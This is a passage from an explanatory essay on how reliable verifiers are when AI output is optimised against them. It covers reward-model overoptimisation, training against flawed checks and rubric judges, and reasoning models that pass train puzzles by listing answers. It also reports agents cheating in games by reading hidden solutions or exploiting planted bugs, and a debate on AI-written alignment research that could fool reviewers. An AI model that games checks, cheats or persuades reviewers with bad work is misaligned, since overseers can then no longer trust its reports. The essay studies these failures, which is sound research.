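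A set of pass-or-fail tests has no passing score to adjust in this way. Even with a reward model, adjusting the score requires a sample of each new generator's answers that are already known to be right.

### Optimising against a reward model

The classic measurements of the second effect come from Gao and colleagues in 2022. They needed a true value they could measure cheaply, so they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its rankings of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the true value.

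The proxy score kept rising. The true score rose at first, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The curves fit

best-of-N: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × ln d),

where α reflects the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then held up in a test with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

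Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true scores. If the proxies' only errors had been independent normal noise, the true score would have kept rising with the proxy score, as in the earlier table for normal errors. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helped.

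Gao and colleagues also tried a larger generator, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the proxy score exceeded the true score by almost the same amount. A stronger generator didn't make the problem worse in this experiment, although two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. They also warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which theirs could not.

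*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified case, in which the true values of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If the training data contain M comparisons, a share r of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the divergence is at most K nats, then

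average gain in true value ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2rM))).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2rM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so choosing among them is guesswork. Even a perfect ranking of the 2rM known responses would only identify the best of 2rM draws from a normal distribution, which is about √(2 ln(2rM)) standard deviations above the mean.

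With 300,000 comparisons and r at 1%, the data can support about 8.7 nats of optimisation and a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise these limits to 11 nats and 4.7 standard deviations. So a fixed verifier can support only a fixed amount of useful optimisation, and adding data raises that amount slowly.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true values and models of up to 4 billion parameters as proxies. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and took the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The highest true score grew roughly as √(ln M), as predicted, although a curve proportional to ln M fitted almost as well. Real reward models do learn about responses they have never seen, so the simplified case probably explains the slow growth better than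 it predicts the exact limits.

### Training against a check that accepts errors

Many developers now train models on tasks where a program checks the answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a small case where they could count every error. A model had to turn six digits into twelve using a table of replacements, and the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so copying it passed the check.

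A model with half a billion parameters was first shown examples of correct answers, copied hints and answers that fail the check, then trained with 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. The verifier accepted 69.5% of the model's answers before reinforcement learning and 99.4% after it, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions followed the same pattern. The false-accept rate, as this report defines it, rose from 56% to 99%, though the verifier did not change.

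Moya and colleagues identify two effects that could explain why copying won even though the verifier rewarded a copied hint exactly as much as a correct answer. First, accepted wrong answers influence each update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so training reinforces them more as they become more common. Second, a change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may make accepted errors even more likely. This second effect can also work in reverse and protect the correct answers.

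The outcome can depend heavily on what share of the accepted responses are wrong before training. In simulations with a much simpler model, the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, training raised both acceptance and correctness. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell throughout.

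Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor could detect the problem from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Information from outside the verifier helped a great deal. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for true correctness, an average of 72 checks per run, and used the results to correct the updates, final correctness was 95.2%.

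The experiment shows how badly training can go wrong, but the researchers had taught the model the shortcut and put it in every prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary case in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model judged which criteria the answer met.

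This judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, in others. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each. The panel took no part in training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

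| Judge used in training | Subject | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weak judge's training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

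Accuracy before training was a poor guide to the size of this difference. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B before training, and about seven times as many during it. The two counts use slightly different definitions, but we would expect the ratio to grow if training exploited the weak judge's errors.

Both judges made much the same kinds of error throughout training. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or were only on the right topic. The generator's size also made little difference. In the medical runs with the weak judge, about 39% of new credits were rejected at the start for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate rose by roughly 25 percentage points by the end for all three. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for two sizes of generator.

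A stronger judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics left out some qualities of a good answer. Even with the stronger judge, panel members who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise.

### Reasoning models that list the answers

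*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) tested finished models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and identifies the ones that go east. The model has to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only that the rule sorts these trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, much like the leap-year program that stores ten answers.

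Helff and colleagues catch such lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same output again. Renaming breaks a list of the old names but not a rule about red cars. This check needs no access to the model's reasoning, and it also caught lists written as rules, such as one saying that a train goes east if it has any of several cars identified by name.

Each model attempted each of 1,000 puzzles once. The last two columns of the table follow from the counts that Helff and colleagues report for each difficulty level.

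| Model | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | False-accept rate | Accepted answers that are real rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 47% | 368 | 69% | 56% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 55% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 68% | 32 | 10% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 80% | 83 | 40% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 | 2% | over 99% |

With more compute for reasoning, GPT-5 Mini solved many more puzzles properly but also took many more shortcuts. Among the puzzles it still couldn't solve, the share it passed with a shortcut rose from zero to 40%. Extra reasoning therefore raised the false-accept rate, but greater capability lowered it. GPT-5, the strongest of these models, took almost no shortcuts, and GPT-5 Nano, the weakest, took by far the most.

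Training with automatic checks seems to matter too. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and several other models that probably or certainly had no such training never took a shortcut, although they solved fewer puzzles. The 32-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3 had some of this training and also took no shortcuts, but its successor, OLMo 3.1, had more of it and took 13 shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues tested the cause directly by training two copies of a smaller OLMo model for about 500 steps. They rewarded one using the original check and the other using the check with renamed objects. In the first run, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The second run had practically no gap. The renaming check removed the incentive to list trains,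 but a rule that mentions no names and fits these trains by accident would still pass both checks.

### Why stronger models can have smaller gaps

The SpecBench results on large programming tasks, from May 2026, seem to contradict the HumanEval result. Zhao and colleagues found that almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests. The gap between the two pass rates was therefore smaller for these models, but even the strongest had one.

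The two results measure different things. If p is the share of programs that are right, f is the false-accept rate and the visible tests accept every right program, then

gap = f × (1 − p).

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, which lowers 1 − p, but the tests may miss more of the mistakes that remain, which raises f. On HumanEval the models wrote programs without seeing the test results, so f had plenty of room to rise. The agents in SpecBench could run the visible tests and keep revising until they passed. This pushes f close to 100% for weak and strong models alike, so the gap is roughly 1 − p, and it shrinks as models improve. (SpecBench counts the share of tests passed instead of the share of programs, but the same reasoning applies approximately.)

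More searching didn't close the gap. In several settings, the worst gaps grew in later steps, as agents fixed one visible failure after another without repairing the underlying design.

Since p depends on the task, the gap should be larger on harder tasks. In SpecBench, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The gap varied a lot between programs of similar size, so size is only a rough measure of difficulty. In the train puzzles, 458 of the 498 shortcuts that Helff and colleagues counted came from the harder half.

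*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied difficulty while keeping the task otherwise the same. The study gave five models three puzzles, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, and access to a set of files. One file contained the solution, and another contained code with a bug that a player could exploit. Software recorded whenever a model used either. The study made the puzzles harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most models and puzzles, cheating became more common at each step, although there were only ten runs for each combination.

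Models may take shortcuts when they can't find a real solution, and SpecBench provides some support for this. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, as the hidden tests do. On a database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, presumably because the agent could do the work once the tests required it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. Better tests therefore seem to help most when the agent can already find the real solution.

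But this can't be the whole explanation. On the 250 hardest train puzzles, GPT-5 found a real rule for 50% and GPT-5 Mini, at high effort, for 44%. They failed about equally often, yet GPT-5 took one shortcut and GPT-5 Mini took 59. Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models understand the task's purpose better. The two models may also have been trained differently, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

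In a wider comparison, Roth and colleagues ran 12 models on 21 games with planted ways to cheat. Capability was a poor predictor of cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated in 8.5% of runs on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9.5%, and Gemma 4 in 9.0%, although Gemma 4 had the lowest rate of wins without cheating. GLM-5.1 had the second-highest rate of wins without cheating, yet it cheated in 25.9% of runs. The models' ranking also changed with the type of cheating. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the planted bug in 28% of runs.

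Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In runs of ten Wordle games, the three models that cheated often took several games to find the hidden solution, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. A short test could therefore miss much of the cheating that would appear in longer use.

The newest models in these comparisons are from the first half of 2026, and more capable ones had come out by December. If the SpecBench pattern holds for the newer models, they will produce fewer spurious solutions on programs of the same size. But people also give stronger models larger projects, where the gaps have been widest, so spurious solutions may not become rarer in practice. A false-accept rate measured on last year's model and tasks could be too high or too low for this year's. Anyone who relies on a verifier would have to measure the rate again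 for each new generator and each harder class of task, which requires some other way to tell which solutions are good.

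## Whether people can recognise a good proposal among persuasive bad ones

Much research has no tests to run, so the only verifier is a person who reads the work and judges it. AI safety researchers have debated one such case, AI-written alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Jan Leike (2022), then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed building an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to do this research and using it to help align more capable systems. He found it much easier to tell whether an idea was promising than to come up with one. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of a million.

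Picking the best of a million proposals applies about 20 bits of selection, with human judgement as the proxy. In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that selecting for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought it was unclear how big a problem this would be. The debate that followed was mostly about how many persuasive bad proposals there are and whether their number matters.

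### Counting persuasive proposals

One commenter on Leike's post considered all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits, each long enough for about 200 words of text. The commenter supposed that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of these strings are coherent English, that 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of the promising ones are correct. A promising proposal drawn at random would then have a 2¹⁰⁰/2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, or about one in 10³⁰.

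The reviewer in this model has an extremely low false-accept rate. Out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coherent texts, the reviewer accepts only 2²⁰⁰, so the rate is about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. But only one coherent text in 2⁹⁰⁰ is a correct proposal, so this rate is still far too high. (It is also less impressive than it looks, because most coherent texts have nothing to do with alignment and are easy to reject.)

The commenter concluded that a system that selects for appearance needs another 100 bits of selection for truth, and that more selection for appearance can't supply them. This assumes that among promising proposals, the most impressive ones are no more likely to be correct than the rest. If they were, selecting for appearance would supply some of the missing bits, as it does when a proxy's errors are normally distributed. The commenter thought the 100 bits could plausibly come from somewhere else.

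Someone then asked whether all 2²⁰⁰ proposals would survive a week of study by a top researcher such as Christiano, or only a quick look. The answer was that fewer proposals would probably remain persuasive as the reviewer spent more time. The first two columns of this table give the guesses from that answer, and the last column assumes that the number of correct proposals stays at 2¹⁰⁰.

| Review | Persuasive proposals | Chance that a random one is correct |
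|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement during training | 2³⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁰⁰ |
| Christiano thinks for a day | 2²⁵⁰ | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| Christiano thinks for a month | 2²⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Christiano thinks for five years | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵ |

Going from a day to a month multiplies the review time by 30, and going from a month to five years multiplies it by 60. Each step removes 50 bits. If the pattern continued, Christiano would need between 150 and 300 years to remove the last 50 bits. Nobody measured these numbers, so they only illustrate how a very thorough review could still be hopeless.

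Wentworth made a more general version of the argument, asking what fraction of all the ten-page documents that a human evaluator would think were good alignment proposals really are good. His rule of thumb was that in a space with many dimensions, each additional complicated requirement shrinks the set of candidates exponentially. Being good is one more such requirement on top of looking good, so documents that meet both are exponentially rarer than documents that only look good. He thought giving the evaluator some assistance would make little difference to this argument.

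Suppose a proposal depends on 100 yes-or-no decisions that the evaluator can't check, and all 100 have to be right. If every combination looks equally good, only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the proposals that look good is actually good. This fraction shrinks exponentially because each additional decision halves it.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano answered that the argument applies as much to human authors as to AI. It would imply that when people try to write something that looks like good alignment work, almost everything they produce is persuasive but bad. He called this "kind of true and kind of not true". He thought we could get much better estimates by imagining we had delegated the work to human sociopaths, who might be able to do good research but would have no qualms about faking it.

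Christiano also thought the answer depends on how long the evaluation is. In a short one, fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work. In a long one, where equally well-informed critics point out flaws, he expected good work to become the easier way to pass. A commenter in the debate about siren worlds had instead expected that fooling the inspector eventually becomes the easier way to raise a score. Both could be right, because Christiano was imagining increasingly strong review of work of a given quality, while the commenter was imagining a fixed inspector and increasingly high scores.

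Christiano also objected that the counting argument makes the evaluator's skill almost irrelevant. If the argument were sound, evaluation would be no easier than generation unless the evaluator was nearly perfect. He thought this was obviously wrong, and took it as a sign that the argument was missing what matters. Wentworth replied that he didn't consider the evaluator's intelligence a key consideration, and agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement.

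Whether an evaluator's skill matters depends on which proposals they receive. If each persuasive proposal is equally likely to reach them, five years of thought instead of a month improves the odds that an accepted proposal is good by a factor of about 10¹⁵, but the proposal is still almost certainly wrong. Skill matters much more if half of the proposals received are good and the evaluator accepts all of those. If they also accept half of the bad ones, 67% of the accepted proposals are good. That share rises to 91% if they accept a tenth of the bad ones, and to 99% if they accept a hundredth. Wentworth's intuition fits the first situation and Christiano's fits the second.

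### Where selection for truth could come from

The count would give the odds of a good proposal only if the generator sampled evenly from persuasive proposals, and no real author does this, as the commenter who proposed the numbers also pointed out. Truth-seeking researchers reach only a tiny part of the 2²⁰⁰ persuasive ideas, and the commenter thinks most of the ideas they reach are among the 2¹⁰⁰ correct ones. An AI that followed the same process as the most truthful researchers would therefore be aligned enough for the job.

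A system that works even occasionally like an honest researcher would produce correct proposals far more often than the number of persuasive bad ones suggests. Suppose that 90% of a system's promising proposals are sampled evenly from the persuasive set, where one in 10³⁰ is correct. The other 10% come from a process like that of an honest researcher whose promising proposals are right half the time. About 5% of the system's promising proposals would then be correct. That share would still be about 5% if persuasive bad proposals were a trillion times more numerous.

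Selection by a reviewer can push the output back towards persuasive bad proposals, but best-of-N sampling, where the reviewer keeps one of N candidates, can make any given kind of output at most N times as likely as in a single draw. If a model writes an irresistible but wrong proposal once in a billion attempts, the best of a million proposals will be one of these at most 0.1% of the time. Training a model to win the reviewer's approval has no such limit. Another commenter on Leike's post therefore suggested training a model only to imitate existing alignment research. Its proposals should then be no more deceptive than the ones people write today, although the commenter noted that the model might still have unintended goals.

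Wentworth had a different answer to the charge that his argument condemns human work. People who write their own proposals can observe the thinking that produced them, and he thought they could get "a ton of bits" from that, which lets them trust the process as well as the output. An author who explains well how the ideas came about can pass on some of this benefit to readers who know what to look for. For a person, faking a whole line of thought is harder than faking its conclusion. Wentworth didn't expect this to hold nearly as well for an AI, whose thinking would probably be very different from ours. An AI might find it easier to make up a line of thought that people can follow than to actually think that way.

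Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay on automating alignment research, makes a similar distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook written by some professors is accurate, you could check its contents or consider who wrote it and how. Most people do some of each. We often have good evidence that human colleagues are honestly trying to do good research. This evidence may be harder to get for an AI, and people would then have to rely more on evaluating the output.

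With AI, though, people can have some evidence about the process that produced a proposal. In the train-puzzle experiment, someone who knew which copy of the model had trained on the flawed check would have had a reason to trust that copy less before reading any of its answers. This evidence is much weaker than knowing that a model is honest, but it comes from outside the proposals.

### Rejecting good proposals to avoid bad ones

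Leike agreed that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell which AI-written proposals only look good. He considered two claims about how well people can evaluate proposals. The stronger claim is that they can tell all the good proposals from the bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If this were true, he thought existing methods of training on human feedback should be enough to produce the first useful AI alignment researcher. He considered the stronger claim unlikely but was not certain it would be false for the earliest systems. The weaker claim is that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they can generate them, and he was fairly optimistic about supervision that relies on this.

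Leike's version of the strong claim allows the reviewer to reject good work. He argued that precision matters much more than recall (the true-accept rate) because more computing can make up for poor recall.

Stricter review makes an accepted proposal more likely to be good only if it rejects a larger share of the bad proposals than of the good ones, and it could do the opposite. An honest proposal may describe its weak points, while one optimised to persuade has none that the reviewer can see. A reviewer who demands fewer visible weaknesses would therefore reject the honest proposal first.

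### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike's plan relied on the common belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one. This seems clearly true for many computational problems. For example, finding numbers that satisfy a set of equations can take a long time, but checking them takes only a moment. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by Wentworth, points out that this intuition comes from NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. The intuition then amounts to the much weaker claim that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy.

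Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

One commenter replied that the same thing happens with piles of sand. Anyone can make a pile more than six inches tall by making it twice that height. But checking whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes precise instruments and a philosophical account of what "tall" means. This doesn't make the job hard to delegate, because the customer can ask for a taller pile. In the same way, someone who asks for a program that halts can make Leike's trade of recall for precision by sending back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

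Another commenter thought the example was unfair because the author of the program hadn't supported the claim that it halts. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes, but it seems to be hard to recognise that a number is such a product, because that means finding its factors. If whoever made the number also supplies the factors, anyone with a computer can check them. A customer could therefore demand a proof with every solution, and reject any solution whose proof is too hard to follow. For software, *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a precise version of the belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking them.

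Wentworth was less confident about sending work back when the author is an adversary, who would look for a program that seems to halt for obvious reasons but doesn't. He thought verification gets hard whenever a claim has to hold for all possible inputs, and that everyday examples of easy checking leave out this requirement. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing a problem carried the death penalty, he expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review. The first commenter replied that under the same penalty, nobody would feel competent to write a paper either. The commenter thought a meaningful probability of catching cheating would be enough for delegating work to AI.

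Whether imperfect review is enough depends on what happens after a failure. If a reviewer catches each faked result with probability 30%, an AI that fakes 20 results has a 99.9% chance of being caught at least once, and its owners can then stop using it. If the first faked result is a plan that people can't reverse once they carry it out, there is a 70% chance that they notice too late.

They also disagreed about software security. Wentworth argued that writing a secure program is easier than verifying that somebody else's program is secure. The commenter accepted this for arbitrary programs, since a defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place, but argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. The commenter had looked at results from a contest for C programs with deliberately hidden flaws, and thought laypeople could recognise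 the flaws quickly after an explanation. Wentworth replied that if some flaws were hard to recognise even when explained, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist. The commenter disagreed, because anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the program.

A third participant asked how this would ever establish that a program is safe. An AI could point out one problem after another, and people could confirm and fix each one. At some point the AI would stop reporting problems. The claim that none are left is a different kind of claim, and nobody in the exchange gave a way for a person to confirm it. Even if people can recognise every flaw someone shows them, they also need a reason to believe that the search for flaws was thorough.

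### Flaws that nobody thinks to look for

Wentworth bases much of his pessimism on everyday purchases. *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* describes a portable air conditioner that buyers on Amazon rated 4.7 out of 5. It blows hot air out of the window through a single hose. That air comes from the room, so warm air from outside flows in to replace it and undoes some of the cooling. The buyers could feel cold air coming out of the machine but apparently didn't think about the warm air coming in.

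In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) claims that most goods have flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would find a flaw he would have paid to fix. For example, a desk and screen can hold the user's neck at an awkward angle, but the pain comes much later, when its cause is no longer obvious. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects alignment research from AI to have the same kind of flaws, because the people who ask for it don't know what to look for.

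Several commenters thought he was attacking the wrong claim, because verification can be hard and still be easier than generation. A buyer missing a flaw in a refrigerator counts against this only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaw. People can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak without knowing how to make one, and they are much better off buying imperfect things from each other than making everything themselves.

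Wentworth answered that a single property could decide whether people survive an AI system. If nobody can verify that property, people can't safely leave the work to others, however easy it is to verify the rest. His candidates included whether a system is strategically deceptive, and whether its idea of "human" still matches ours in new situations. Mark, a commenter, replied that deception takes many forms, some of which people can detect. Finding the simpler forms would be evidence that a training method produces deceptive systems, and developers could then change the method or stop. This is a good reply if the detectable and undetectable forms tend to occur together.

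Complexity theory probably doesn't help much here, though some comments tried to settle the matter by asking how many real problems are in NP. Wentworth gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't specify a test for it even with unlimited computing power, because he doesn't know his own values well enough. If an AI gave him a proof that one model was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what he wants. Being able to check proofs quickly doesn't help in such cases, because nobody has stated the problem.

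Wentworth saw about zero chance that Christiano is right about verification, but a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI anyway. At least one commenter said Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view, and Christiano didn't take part in the discussion. Another commenter found it funny that so many clever people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers, and this disagreement is slight evidence that at least some questions don't.

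### Cryptography and philosophy

In the original exchange, Leike's supporters argued that if people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, they won't adopt good proposals from human researchers either, so the problem is not specific to AI. A commenter on Leike's post thought people would probably adopt a bad proposal, because they are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. The commenter added that turning the argument into mathematics helps less than one might hope, because someone still has to argue informally that the mathematical concepts match the things we care about. The commenter cited the history of philosophy and of cryptography (the design of codes and ciphers) as evidence.

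The reply was that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than designing one, and recognising an attack is easier than inventing one. People make mistakes, but many of the famous ones involved fairly obvious gaps. If AI labour had made it easy to look for something better, those gaps would have been a good reason to look.

The first commenter responded with the example of AES, a cipher used all over the world. Cryptographers put a great deal of effort into learning how to recognise a good cipher, largely by discovering the kinds of attack it has to withstand. The commenter guessed that designing AES with this knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much work. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, and if somebody worked out how to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, finding one might be trivial by comparison.

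These two claims are compatible, because the reply is about how hard it is to judge one more cipher today, while the AES argument is about how hard it is to learn to judge ciphers at all. Cryptographers had done most of that learning before they chose AES, and Wentworth thinks alignment researchers have hardly begun theirs. In his view, checking is easy in mathematics and physics because these fields have precise, robust definitions, which alignment lacks for its central concepts. Christiano answered that people can also recognise a good definition much more easily than they can invent one. If so, AI could help with this stage too, although reviewers might fail to notice when a definition only seems right.

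The commenter who raised AES thought that cryptography is easier than alignment and that philosophy is the better comparison. Attackers can demonstrate that a cipher is broken, but philosophers have no similar way to end a dispute.

### Research that experiments or proofs can check

Carlsmith divides alignment research into three kinds according to how people can evaluate it. Some tasks have a number to improve, such as training efficiency, and are relatively easy to evaluate. A lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people can use experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. He is optimistic about evaluating this kind because people have a good record of evaluating science. He calls the rest conceptual research, where experiments and proofs don't help much and people can only think about the arguments.

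This classification depends on how people can check a result, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Researchers already disagree about which existing alignment work is good, and this disagreement puts a lower limit on how often they are wrong. If two researchers reach opposite verdicts on 40% of proposals, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 20%. Agreement would be less informative, because people who learned the subject from the same papers may make the same mistakes, as the panels of language-model judges did.

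Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check. AI systems could do a great deal of experimental work on evaluation itself, such as testing which supervision methods are reliable and finding ways to detect a model that is working against its supervisors. People could then use the results when they hand over conceptual research to AI. He also takes some comfort that other fields have the same problem, because companies that want AI to do biology or to improve AI itself will spend money on learning how to evaluate that work. But the stakes may be lower in those fields, and the solutions may come too late.

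His optimism about direct human evaluation applies to AI systems that are about as good as the best human researchers and are not deliberately working against people. Reviewing their work is similar to judging a colleague's, which researchers do all the time. A model that was trying to sabotage the research would be much harder to review.

Critics of the essay doubted that experiments can settle as much as it claimed. One of them had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, and found that some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The critic believed that the method behind the shorter figure measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two cells, and that its users had assumed without noticing that this was the same as the reabsorption time. Repeating the measurements would only confirm both figures, so an experimenter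 who never questioned the assumption could collect data indefinitely without finding the mistake.

Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this explanation, an experiment can probably test it. The critic agreed that he could usually verify a missing idea when an AI supplied one, but he couldn't verify an AI's answer that a paper had nothing missing. He had already seen language models approve of work that contained a basic confusion. A partial test would be to give the AI papers with known conceptual errors and count how many it finds. This would measure how often the AI misses errors that people already understand, but it could still miss errors that they don't.

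## Checks that stay reliable in very large spaces

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, whereas reviewers who disagree about a research proposal may never find out who was right. If the check never accepts a wrong proof, there is no precision ceiling, however many wrong proofs there are. If it also accepts every good candidate, the chance of success equals the coverage, which is the chance that the search includes at least one good candidate. For example, if one candidate in a billion is good, a search through three billion succeeds 95% of the time, and the roughly one billion bad candidates for every good one do no harm beyond the computing time they take.

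The false-accept rate can be above zero as long as it is much smaller than the share of candidates that are good. In this example, a rate of one in 100 billion would keep precision at 99%. The test suites and panels of judges described so far all have far higher rates.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. For example, it can check a proof that the square of an even number is even. AI companies mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013.

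1. They write the statement in Lean's language: for every whole number n, if n = 2k for some whole number k, then n² = 2m for some whole number m.
2. They write a proof, which here amounts to choosing m = 2k². Authors usually give hints, such as "simplify both sides", instead of writing out every step.
3. Lean expands the hints into a complete proof with every step explicit.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the complete proof. It checks that each step follows, by one of a fixed set of rules, from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. One such rule allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

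The hints can come from a professor, a language model or a random process, because the kernel checks only the finished steps. For the same reason, a bug in the software that expands the hints should do no harm. The kernel also checks the ten-millionth step the same way as the first, whereas a human reviewer gets tired and starts to skim.

In an extreme case from November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean long, far too many for anyone to read. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in about three. A third checker at first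 hit a computation limit in five of the 175,187 files, then accepted them when the mathematician Andrew Sutherland raised the limit. False rejections like these are inconvenient but easy to correct.

### Large searches with an exact check

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The conventional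 paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

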